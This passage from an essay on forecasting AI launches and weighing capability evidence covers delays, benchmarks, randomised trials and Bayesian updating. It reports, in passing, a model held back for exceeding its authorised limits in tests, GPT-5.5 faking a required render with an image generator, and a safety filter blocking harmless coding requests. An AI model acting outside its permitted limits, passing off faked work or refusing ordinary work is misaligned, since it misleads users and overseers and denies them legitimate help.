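Apple's case is the best documented. At its developer conference on 10 June 2024, Apple showed a version of its voice assistant Siri that could draw on a user's information and take actions in apps. In September, it advertised these features with the iPhone 16. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) links to a July 2024 post that put the new Siri's arrival in spring 2025.

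On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that the delayed Siri features would come in "the coming year", according to MacTech's *Apple's class action lawsuit over the delayed 'more personalized' Siri* (2026). It also withdrew the advertisements. Apple missed this second date by six months if "the coming year" meant the next twelve months, but met it if the phrase meant 2026. Anyone writing a forecast question about such a promise has to pick one reading and state the last day that counts.

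AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reported the public release on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the announcement. The release was about a year and a half past the original target, roughly five times the average delay in the 1985–1995 sample. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* reported that Apple had built the assistant with Google, using Gemini technology. A forecaster who in 2024 had judged only how fast Apple's own models were improving would have missed the possibility that Apple would get the technology from someone else.

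At release, users had to switch the new Siri on, and some had to join a waitlist. It worked only in English, the full version needed a recent iPhone, and some features had daily limits. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* adds that the new Siri was not available in China at launch, or on iPhones in the European Union. The answer to whether it had arrived would therefore have been different for American owners of new iPhones than for iPhone owners worldwide on the same day.

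Buyers sued Apple for false advertising, and Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle. MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026) reports that each eligible American buyer could claim $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claimed. Levine's *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (2026) reports that a court document of 17 July recorded preliminary approval and that buyers had until 21 December 2026 to claim. Apple did not admit fault, so the settlement doesn't establish whether Apple knew in 2024 that it would miss the date. Wu and colleagues say this kind of intent is very hard to prove.

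Apple did gradually release the text editing, image generation and ChatGPT features it had announced alongside the new Siri, according to Engadget's *Apple will pay $250 million for failing to deliver its AI-powered Siri*. A forecast that "Apple Intelligence", Apple's name for the whole package, would be available by the end of 2025 could therefore fairly be called right, even though the new Siri was missing. The most ambitious feature in a package needs its own forecast because the package can arrive without it.

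OpenAI gave launch timelines for o3-mini and o3 in the same broadcast, and the one for o3-mini proved much more reliable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards. It launched o3-mini on 31 January. In February, Altman said OpenAI would include o3 in a later system, GPT-5, instead of releasing it separately. He reversed this on 4 April and promised o3 in "a couple of weeks". OpenAI released it twelve days later.

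OpenAI kept both of the specific, short-term promises. At one point it appeared to cancel the vague one, that o3 would follow shortly after the smaller model. Two kept promises are too few to overturn the finding that short notice did not reduce delays in the older software. But it is reasonable to trust a date more if the developer says it has finished training the model and is preparing to launch it.

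Tesla has a long enough record to be its own reference class. Elon Musk has repeatedly said that self-driving cars were about a year away, and Tesla has missed those dates by years. A forecaster should give that record more weight than the 3.5-month figure for ordinary software. Yet Tesla did begin carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, so the missed dates did not mean that the service would never start.

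### Delay, cancellation, restricted access and weaker versions

A product that misses its promised date may be delayed or cancelled, and the difference matters for any later deadline. Companies may avoid announcing a cancellation, and they can reverse one, as OpenAI did with o3. A forecaster should therefore put a separate probability on the product never arriving, and raise it if the company stops mentioning the product or reassigns the people working on it.

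Restricted access means that some people can use the product, but the people the forecast is about cannot. Claude Mythos was restricted in this way in March 2026, when selected customers were testing it. A hospital forecasting when it can use such a model needs to know whether it is likely to be selected. A security official worried about misuse should treat the model as already existing, because its developer and those customers can use it.

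A company can meet its announced date with a weaker version of the product by dropping whatever is causing the delay. OpenAI released Sora within the year it had promised, but the public got a faster version that made shorter clips than the preview. A question about only whether "Sora" is available would resolve yes. If the forecast depends on minute-long videos, the question has to include that requirement. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that studies of delays based only on dates miss the cases where a company launched on time by lowering the quality.

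Developers also hold back products for safety reasons. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. That decision lowers the chance that customers will have the model by a given date. It is weak evidence about whether the model can do difficult work, since a very capable agent can still take actions that nobody permitted.

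An earlier case shows that treating a safety hold as a technical failure can be misleading. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse. It released the full model nine months later, in November, and outsiders could confirm that it wrote long passages of coherent text.

When a developer says it is holding back a product for safety reasons, that does not prove the product has the announced capability. A developer with a disappointing model has a reason to call it too dangerous rather than admit that it performs poorly, and outsiders usually can't test an unreleased model. The explanation is more convincing if the developer publishes the test results or lets an independent group examine the model. Even if the capability is real, some safety problems also make a product less useful. A company that wants an agent to manage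 its payments can't use one that ignores spending limits, however skilled it is.

### A worked date forecast

Suppose a developer previews an AI agent on 1 December and promises to release it by 31 March. In the preview, the agent books and pays for a business trip without help. A travel company wants to know the chance that any paying customer will be able to use the agent for this by 30 June, three months after the promised date.

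| Step | Share assumed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software that shipped no more than three months late, 1985–1995 | 53% | 53% |
| Replace with a higher share for online release | 65% | 65% |
| The developer doesn't cancel the agent | 90% | 59% |
| Any paying customer can use it | 85% | 50% |
| It can book and pay without help | 80% | 40% |

Only the 53 percent comes directly from data. The increase to 65 percent is a judgement guided by the shorter delays in the survey by Wu and colleagues, who don't report how many products were more than three months late. If the delays of the late products followed an exponential distribution with an average of 9.3 weeks, about 83 percent of all the products would have arrived on time or no more than three months late. The forecast is closer to 53 percent than to 83 percent because the agent is innovative and the developer may have announced it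 early to answer a competitor.

The 10 percent chance of cancellation is much lower than the 30 percent for software projects in general, because this developer has already shown the agent publicly. The 85 percent is below 100 because the developer might release the agent only to selected customers, either for safety reasons or because it lacks computing power. The 80 percent is below 100 because the released version might book the trip but ask the user to pay. Each share applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one, so the 80 percent is the chance that the feature is present if the agent is openly on sale by 30 June.

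The final forecast is 32 percent with the original first figure of 53 percent, but about 51 percent if a different reference class raises that figure to 83 percent. The travel company could therefore use 40 percent, though the exact number is not very reliable. If the company only needs some customers to have some version of the agent, the right figure is the 59 percent from the third row.

The forecast should also change as time passes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 29 percent of products were on time. Allowing for the 10 percent chance of cancellation, the agent has about a 26 percent chance of release by 31 March and a 59 percent chance by 30 June. If 31 March passes without a release, the chance of one by 30 June becomes

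(0.59 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26),

or about 44 percent. Multiplying by the 85 and 80 percent for open access and the payment feature gives about 30 percent, down from 40.

News from the developer could raise or lower the forecast further. Another video of the agent booking a trip should hardly change it, because the developer could already make one in December. A published price, instructions for customers or an open trial would justify a higher forecast, since developers usually prepare these only when a launch is close. If the developer instead replaces 31 March with "later this year", the travel company should make a new forecast, treating 31 December as the promised date and trusting it less because the developer missed the first one.

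## Testing whether a released system does the advertised work

Once the trip-booking agent is on sale, the travel company can look at how it performs instead of relying on the preview. Users post their impressions within hours, and independent testers publish scores within days or weeks. Controlled trials take months, and by then the developer has often replaced the system.

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how well they show whether a system does the advertised work for the people who would use it.

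| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised trial | How much the system changes people's results | Slow, usually small, and often about an old model |
| 2 | Independent task suite | What share of a fixed set of tasks the system completes | The tasks are tidier than most jobs |
| 3 | Sustained paid use | That buyers who have seen the failures still want the system | Doesn't reveal which work it does, or how well |
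| 4 | Measured output | Whether people produce more of something countable | The count can rise without more useful work |
| 5 | User reports | That a use is possible, and which failures to look for | Nobody counts the attempts |

The ranking assumes that all the evidence is about the same system. A careful trial of an old model can be a worse guide to the current one than a small, recent test. This problem is growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

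### User reports and independent tests

The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and published its verdict on launch day. Its writers had used over 20 billion tokens on every practical task they could think of, and they placed Astra in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Their experience and unusually heavy use make the report better evidence than a casual post. But a reader can't tell how many of the tasks failed or how much of the output they corrected, and people who get a model early may be more enthusiastic than later customers.

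A small set of tasks can test a released system quickly. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 one day after Anthropic released it. The test used 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. All 63 runs cost $75, or about $1.30 per success. For someone who builds websites with Rails, this is more useful than a general programming score. However, the median run took 5.4 minutes, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle a project lasting weeks.

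Scores on professional work depend heavily on the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. On GDPx, which also covers finance and law, the same model scores only 12 percent, which is the top score. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (*GDPx*, 2026) introduced that suite in November, with tasks from eleven fields that they expect to produce the most AI revenue.

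Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) describes GDPx, a test that gives agents up to eight hours per task and, in finance, requires them to find what they need among thousands of files. Every model scored zero in law. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task, or about $430 per success. Safety filters lowered some scores, and GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first if you leave out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. As with the puzzles that o3 left unanswered, the full score suits a forecast of what customers will get from the model but understates what it could do without the filter.

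Both suites involve commercial interests. Mercor's own experts helped write the APEX tasks, and fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the GDPx tasks. Those start-ups have a reason to show that current models need more training.

An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. This is some of the newest evidence available, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only on 17 November 2026. But it covers only one research organisation, and a model that falls short of the standard can still save an employee a lot of time.

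A product can also change while keeping the same name. Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter that passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that it then scored 54.8 percent on a software engineering test, about 10 points less than in June, because the filter also caught harmless programming requests. Its results on professional services tasks hardly changed. A programming score for "Fable 5" is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the test.

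### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that people have already been paid to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from 358 Upwork freelancers, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and about $633.

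An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| System | Automation rate | Maximum spending per project |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% | $30 |
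| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Better models explain only part of the increase. The newer agents also had bigger budgets, up to 24 hours per project and access to over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could improve it. Fable 5's larger budget is less of an advantage than it seems, because its tokens cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's.

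Chance also affects the scores. With 240 projects, a score of 15.8 percent is compatible with a long-run rate of roughly 12 to 21 percent. Fable 5's lead over the other two newer models is probably real, but the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is about five projects and could easily be due to chance.

Scale Labs reports that its reviewers agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that they agree about which projects succeed, because reviewers will usually agree when almost every project fails. Two reviewers who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time.

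The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge as a cheaper alternative to human grading and adjusted it until it matched the human results for older models. Its scores for newer models were much too high. It gave 17.9 percent to GPT-5.5 and 18.8 percent to Opus 4.8, while human graders gave them 6.3 and 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. It made a crude model and faked the picture with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models roughly correctly, so it was useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they could do.

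The RLI also gives a reason not to convert METR's time horizons into forecasts about other kinds of work. Using those horizons means assuming that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds reasonably well for programming, but on the RLI the models did no worse on longer projects. They could finish some digital art in minutes, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

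The RLI excludes work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as scores on the RLI and two similar benchmarks rise. They warn that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

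Fable 5 has the top score on the leaderboard, at 15.8 percent, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The newest systems may well score higher, so 15.8 percent is a starting point for a forecast about late 2026.

### Randomised trials

A task suite measures what a system can do alone, but most people use AI as an assistant. To find out how much an assistant helps, researchers can randomly decide who may use it, or on which tasks. Randomizing tends to even out differences in people's skill and task difficulty between the work where AI is allowed and the work where it isn't.

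METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Their mistake is a good reason to rank user reports last.

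The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. AI cut working time by 18 percent for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. It cut time by 4 percent for the new recruits, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance.

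METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks in case METR told them to do the work without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

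Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take equally long by hand. AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 60 percent on the other three. The average saving is 21.5 percent, but if the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will measure only 5 percent. METR therefore thinks its results probably understate the real benefit, though it can't tell by how much.

Readers can also get the sign wrong. METR writes the original group's time saving as −18 percent, where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) write that the second trial left the original group's estimate essentially unchanged. They appear to have mistaken the 18 percent saving for another slowdown. A forecaster who relied on their summary would have missed the change from a slowdown to a speedup.

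A trial outside programming had a different weakness, because few participants finished the tasks. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported on 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with AI and five without completed it.

The laboratory trial tested a physical skill directly, which no written exam can do, and it is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It could not settle whether AI helped a little, because so few participants succeeded that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. The novices also used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about what people could do with late-2026 models.

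### Counting what people produce

Companies' records cover far more people than trials do. In July 2026, a study by He and colleagues reported that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from 802 developers had reached 2.09 times the baseline. The increase is large, but developers can split the same work into more requests, and a team may reject some of them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. The two percentages would be consistent if programmers spent only part of their time writing code. Suppose a release takes 36 hours of writing code and 64 hours of planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180 percent, it takes 13 hours instead of 36. The release then takes 77 hours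 instead of 100, so the team can produce 30 percent more releases.

Alternatively, developers may be writing longer code than they need, or starting projects that they will release later, in which case the 30 percent would grow with time. A forecaster would have been badly wrong so far to expect three times as much software because of the 180 percent, or to conclude from the downloads that AI had not affected programmers at all.

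Extra code can also create work for other people. Michels and colleagues cite data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In that data, individual developers kept their gains, but time spent reviewing code rose by 441 percent and bugs per developer grew several times faster than the gains. A company that measures only the programmer who uses the AI will miss the time that colleagues lose.

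The size of the benefit seems to depend on how broadly researchers measure it. In a study of 95 developers, GitHub's own researchers found that its AI assistant made writing a small web server 55 percent faster. A later field experiment at three organisations found that developers completed 26 percent more tasks per week with AI. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI helps more with new code than with old and complicated programs, where it may even slow people down. No study in their review was designed to test this explanation. METR's second trial offers slight evidence against it, because the newly recruited programmers worked on a wider range of projects, including newer ones, yet saved less time than the original group. The trial's selection problems weaken that comparison too.

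Some companies publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75 percent of new code in 2026. This share measures how much typing people have handed over to AI, and it could be high even if engineers weren't finishing projects any sooner.

### Why good scores can lead to little use

Tests usually have a clear goal, while much of skilled work consists of deciding what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred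 their own approach. But an agent that passes every programming test could still fail at this task, because those tests don't require it to work out which experiments would make a convincing paper.

Tests also leave out context. Someone who has maintained a program for ten years knows why an odd line of code is there and which customer depends on it, and often nobody has written this down. Michels and colleagues argue that AI does best where a computer can check the result, for example by running tests; without such a check, a mistake can look like good work.

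A person then has to do the checking, and that can cost more than the AI does. Suppose a client pays *F* for a freelancer's work and considers trying an AI agent first. The attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and the client will accept the result with probability *p*. If the agent fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer, so the expected cost is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

Trying the agent first saves money only if *a* + *c* is less than *pF*. For the RLI's average project of $633 and Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent, *pF* is about $100, so a run that used the full $150 budget would lose money even before the cost of checking. At a success rate of 60 percent, the limit would be $380, which would leave enough for a few hours of checking. The client could also improve the result by using the agent only for the kinds of project at which it usually succeeds.

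False alarms use up time in the same way. When someone ran Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the widely used program curl in May 2026, it reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Curl's maintainers accepted one after review.

Failures that are rare on each task can still matter to a business. Signal65, an analyst firm, found that Fable 5.1 completed 98.6 percent of single office jobs. At that rate, the chance that five jobs in a row succeed is about 93 percent. Signal65 puts it at about 90 percent for the hardest role it tested, when the steps in which the model looks up information are included. A travel company that gave the model 10,000 bookings a month would get about 140 wrong ones at the single-job failure rate of 1.4 percent. If the model can't tell which ones are wrong, an employee has to check all 10,000 or the company has to accept that some customers will be stranded.

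Average scores can hide this inconsistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5 percent to 91 percent, with the higher figure applying if every question were equally hard for the model. The five-attempt figure is more useful to someone who plans to let the model work unsupervised.

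A service can also work well because of people its customers never see. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, uses the label "hemming and hawing" for predictions that seem to have come true only because companies don't disclose the people helping the machine. His main example is Waymo. Its taxis sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and gig workers earn around $20 through an app for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

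During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. So many cars sent confirmation requests at once that Waymo's remote staff fell behind, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Waymo said it had introduced the requests as a precaution when the service was smaller and was now reducing the need for them. This remote help makes little difference to a passenger on an ordinary day, who still gets a ride with nobody driving, but someone forecasting Waymo's profits or its service in an emergency needs to know how many helpers it requires per car.

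### Brooks's time scales and the growth of ChatGPT

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes longer.
- Hype can spread within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and later found them on nearly every bus that advertised AI.
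- Adoption on a large scale typically takes software 20 years or more, and hardware longer.
- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use.

Brooks's example for software is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991, but he dates Microsoft's adoption of it to 2012. For hardware, he recalls a 1987 talk about a car driving itself near Munich. Waymo now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

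ChatGPT's growth contradicts the 20-year claim if "scale" means the number of users. OpenAI released it in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, about one in seven people in the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53 percent of the population adopted generative AI as a whole within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

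Brooks seems to require more than widespread use. He attributes the delay to companies, which don't immediately "re-engineer their business" around new software. He says every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years, yet he measures the delay up to the point when a big company changed its practices. By that standard, a billion people asking a chatbot questions doesn't refute him. But nobody can fully test his claim on ChatGPT until the 2040s, and his evidence is a few examples he chose himself. When a reader suggested that adoption might be speeding up, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake" and offered no further data.

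Rodney Brooks's record deserves some weight. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and has reviewed them every year since. He judges that they have held up pretty well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He grades the predictions himself, but he leaves the original wording in place so that others can check it. He also admits a miss that counts against his general view. He did not foresee that complicated hardware could grow as rapidly as the Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by early 2018 and 582 times by early 2026.

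ChatGPT is a better reference class than Linux for forecasting how many people will try a cheap app on a phone they already own. Brooks's slow cases are more relevant for forecasting when hospitals or banks will have rebuilt their work around AI, although 20 years should be one possibility among several.

The number of users is a poor measure of capability. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day. The number also depends on price and publicity, so the twelvefold growth since 2023 doesn't mean the system became twelve times as good. Claude Mythos had few users when Anthropic restricted access to it, but that didn't mean it was weak. A model that fails at most freelance projects can still have a billion satisfied users if they mainly bring it tasks it does well.

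Sustained paid use is more informative, since the buyers have seen the failures and keep paying. The programmers who turned down METR's $50 an hour rather than work without AI gave strong evidence that they valued it. But METR's first trial had shown that programmers can believe AI saves them time when it slows them down, and some may like it because it makes the work less tiring. AI companies' revenue has the same limitation, because it measures what customers pay rather than how much they get done.

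Forecasters can learn from what customers have stopped paying other people to do. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This suggests that many clients were still paying people to work with AI instead of giving it the whole project, which fits the low scores on the RLI. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers. The travel company could get better evidence by asking the agent's existing customers whether they renewed at full price, what share of trips they let the agent book without a check, and how many employees they still keep to fix its mistakes.

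## Turning the evidence into a probability

A buyer who has a video, an outside test score and a few customers' answers can combine them into one forecast with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence.

### A worked update

Suppose a developer announces an agent that matches a company's bank statements to its invoices. An accountancy firm wants to estimate the probability that, within six months, customers will be able to buy a version that does this correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The inputs below are illustrative.

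The firm looks up 20 earlier announcements of similar office software and finds that 4 came true in time, so it starts at 20 percent. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

The developer has released a polished video. The firm thinks that 90 percent of developers with a true claim would release one, as would 60 percent of those with a false claim. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 27 percent.

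An independent group then repeats the result on held-out tasks. The firm had put the chance of this at 80 percent if the claim was true and 10 percent if it was false, a ratio of 8. The odds become 0.375 × 8 = 3, and the forecast rises to 75 percent.

The same calculation may be easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary announcements.

| Announcements | Claim true | Claim false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
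| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| With a polished video | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| With a video and a successful replication | 144 | 48 | 75% |

If the group had tried to repeat the result and failed, the firm would have been left with the other 36 true claims and 432 false ones, and its forecast would have fallen to 8 percent. Before the test, the firm could expect its forecast to become either 75 or 8 percent. The average of those two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is 27 percent, the same as the forecast before the test. A forecaster who expects next month's launch to raise the forecast on average should therefore raise it today.

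The ratio of 8 depends on how far an agent's true success rate usually falls below the claimed rate when a claim is false. Suppose the group uses 20 tasks and counts 16 or more successes as a replication. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time in the long run has a 63 percent chance of passing, compared with 24 percent for an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and 5 percent for one that succeeds 60 percent of the time. A pass is therefore about 12 times as likely from the 80 percent agent as from the 60 percent agent, but less than 3 times as likely as from the 70 percent agent.

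Since the firm invented most of its inputs, it should check how much each one matters.

| Change to the inputs | After the video | After the replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Start at 10% | 14% | 57% |
| Start at 40% | 50% | 89% |
| Developers with false claims release videos as often as others | 20% | 67% |
| Only 30% of false claims come with a video | 43% | 86% |
| All true claims pass the replication | 27% | 79% |
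| 30% of false claims pass the replication | 27% | 50% |
| 2% of false claims pass the replication | 27% | 94% |

Raising the chance that a true claim passes from 80 to 100 percent adds only 4 points to the probability that the claim is true, while raising the chance that a false one passes from 10 to 30 percent subtracts 25. The firm should therefore focus on how a weak agent could have passed. For example, the held-out tasks may have been simpler than its clients' accounts.

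The final forecast also depends heavily on the starting figure. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a long-run rate from about 6 to 44 percent, which would put the final forecast between 43 and 90 percent. The firm can still use 75 percent to make a decision, but a colleague who chose a different reference class might well get 60 percent.

### Repeated reports and silence

If ten news sites covered the developer's video and the firm counted each article as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would multiply its odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. Its forecast would rise from 20 to 94 percent even though nobody outside the developer had tried the agent.

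The mistake is to ignore what the firm already knows. The ratio for a second piece of evidence is

P(second | first, claim true) ÷ P(second | first, claim false),

where P means "the probability of" and the line means "given". Once the video is public, news sites will report on it about as readily whether or not the agent works, so the ratio for each article is close to 1. The many articles that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with its predecessor's 7.8 percent repeated a single faulty comparison, and a reader who had seen twenty of them knew no more than one who had seen the first. A journalist who gave the accounting agent a fresh set of invoices would add something.

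Tests by independent groups can overlap too. If a second group repeats the replication with the same harness and similar tasks, any flaw that helped a weak agent pass the first time will probably help it again. The firm might give the second pass a 90 percent chance if the claim is true and 50 percent if it is false, a ratio of 1.8. The forecast would rise from 75 to 84 percent. Treating the second test as fully independent would have raised it to 96 percent.

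If a developer would probably have published a good score, its silence is evidence that the score was poor. Suppose a company reports the same coding benchmark at nearly every launch, and a forecaster thinks it would publish a good score 95 percent of the time and a poor one 30 percent of the time. If the next launch post leaves the benchmark out, the likelihood ratio for a good score is 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or 0.07, which lowers a 50 percent chance of a good score to 7 percent. Another company might publish only 20 percent of its good scores and 10 percent of its poor ones. If it leaves the benchmark out, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89, which lowers a 50 percent chance only to 47 percent.

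Silence also counts for more as a deadline approaches. If the accounting agent's developer normally gives a month's notice of a release, hearing nothing in the first month means little. After five months, the firm might think the silence three times as likely if the claim is going to fail as if it is going to come true, which would lower its forecast from 75 to 50 percent.

A company may keep quiet about a good result that would bring it trouble, and its silence is then little evidence against the capability. Forecasters can also miss a result and assume that none was announced. In late 2024, the AI Digest told people taking its survey that the best score on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, was 35 percent. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) acknowledges that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1, a result the survey's organisers did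 not know about.

### What o3's announcement did to forecasts

That survey offers a rare test of how much an announcement helps forecasters, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open (30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025). One question asked what the best FrontierMath score would be by the end of 2025. The organisers first listed the best score so far as 2 percent. After the announcement they changed it to 24 percent, which they had estimated from OpenAI's claims and marked as unconfirmed because they weren't sure how much o3's answers had cost.

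The median forecast was 40 percent and the outcome was 40.7, even though the o3 that OpenAI later released, a different model, got only about 10 percent in Epoch AI's first test and 18.7 percent in its best one. This close match is weak evidence for trusting an unverified score, because the median combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the survey's leaderboard who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, or roughly 10 and 50 percent. A different closing date would have changed the mix of people and probably the combined median.

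The announcement still cut the forecasts' error by about two thirds. Someone who dismissed it would have kept a forecast for December 2025 that o3 had apparently already beaten in December 2024.

Knowing the released model's score in advance might have made a forecaster less accurate. The pooled forecast was 16 points above the 24 percent baseline. A forecaster who expected the same gain from the released model's 10 percent would have predicted 26 percent, well below the outcome. OpenAI's score was a poor guide to the o3 that customers got in April, but an early sign of what models could do by the end of the year.

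Some forecasters moved too far. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7 percent from 15 forecasters in February 2025. The outcome was 25 points lower, below the middle half of the forecasts, which ran from 52 to 78.5 percent. Epoch AI's analyst also expected too much, predicting in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50 percent. He later blamed this partly on giving o3's sudden jump too much weight. He had also reasoned that about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so a model that could handle most graduate problems might score close to 75 percent. In practice, those levels did not cleanly separate the problems models could solve from the ones they couldn't.

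One case like this proves little, even with hundreds of forecasters, because they were all predicting the same number. Suppose striking launch scores are good guides to the next year 80 percent of the time under one theory and 50 percent of the time under another. A single success favours the first theory by 1.6 to 1, which raises its probability from 50 percent to only 62 percent. Eight successes in ten cases would raise it to 87 percent. The test was also faulty, and models scored higher after Epoch AI corrected it in 2026. On a sound test, the forecasts of around 50 percent might have been accurate.

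### The survey's other results

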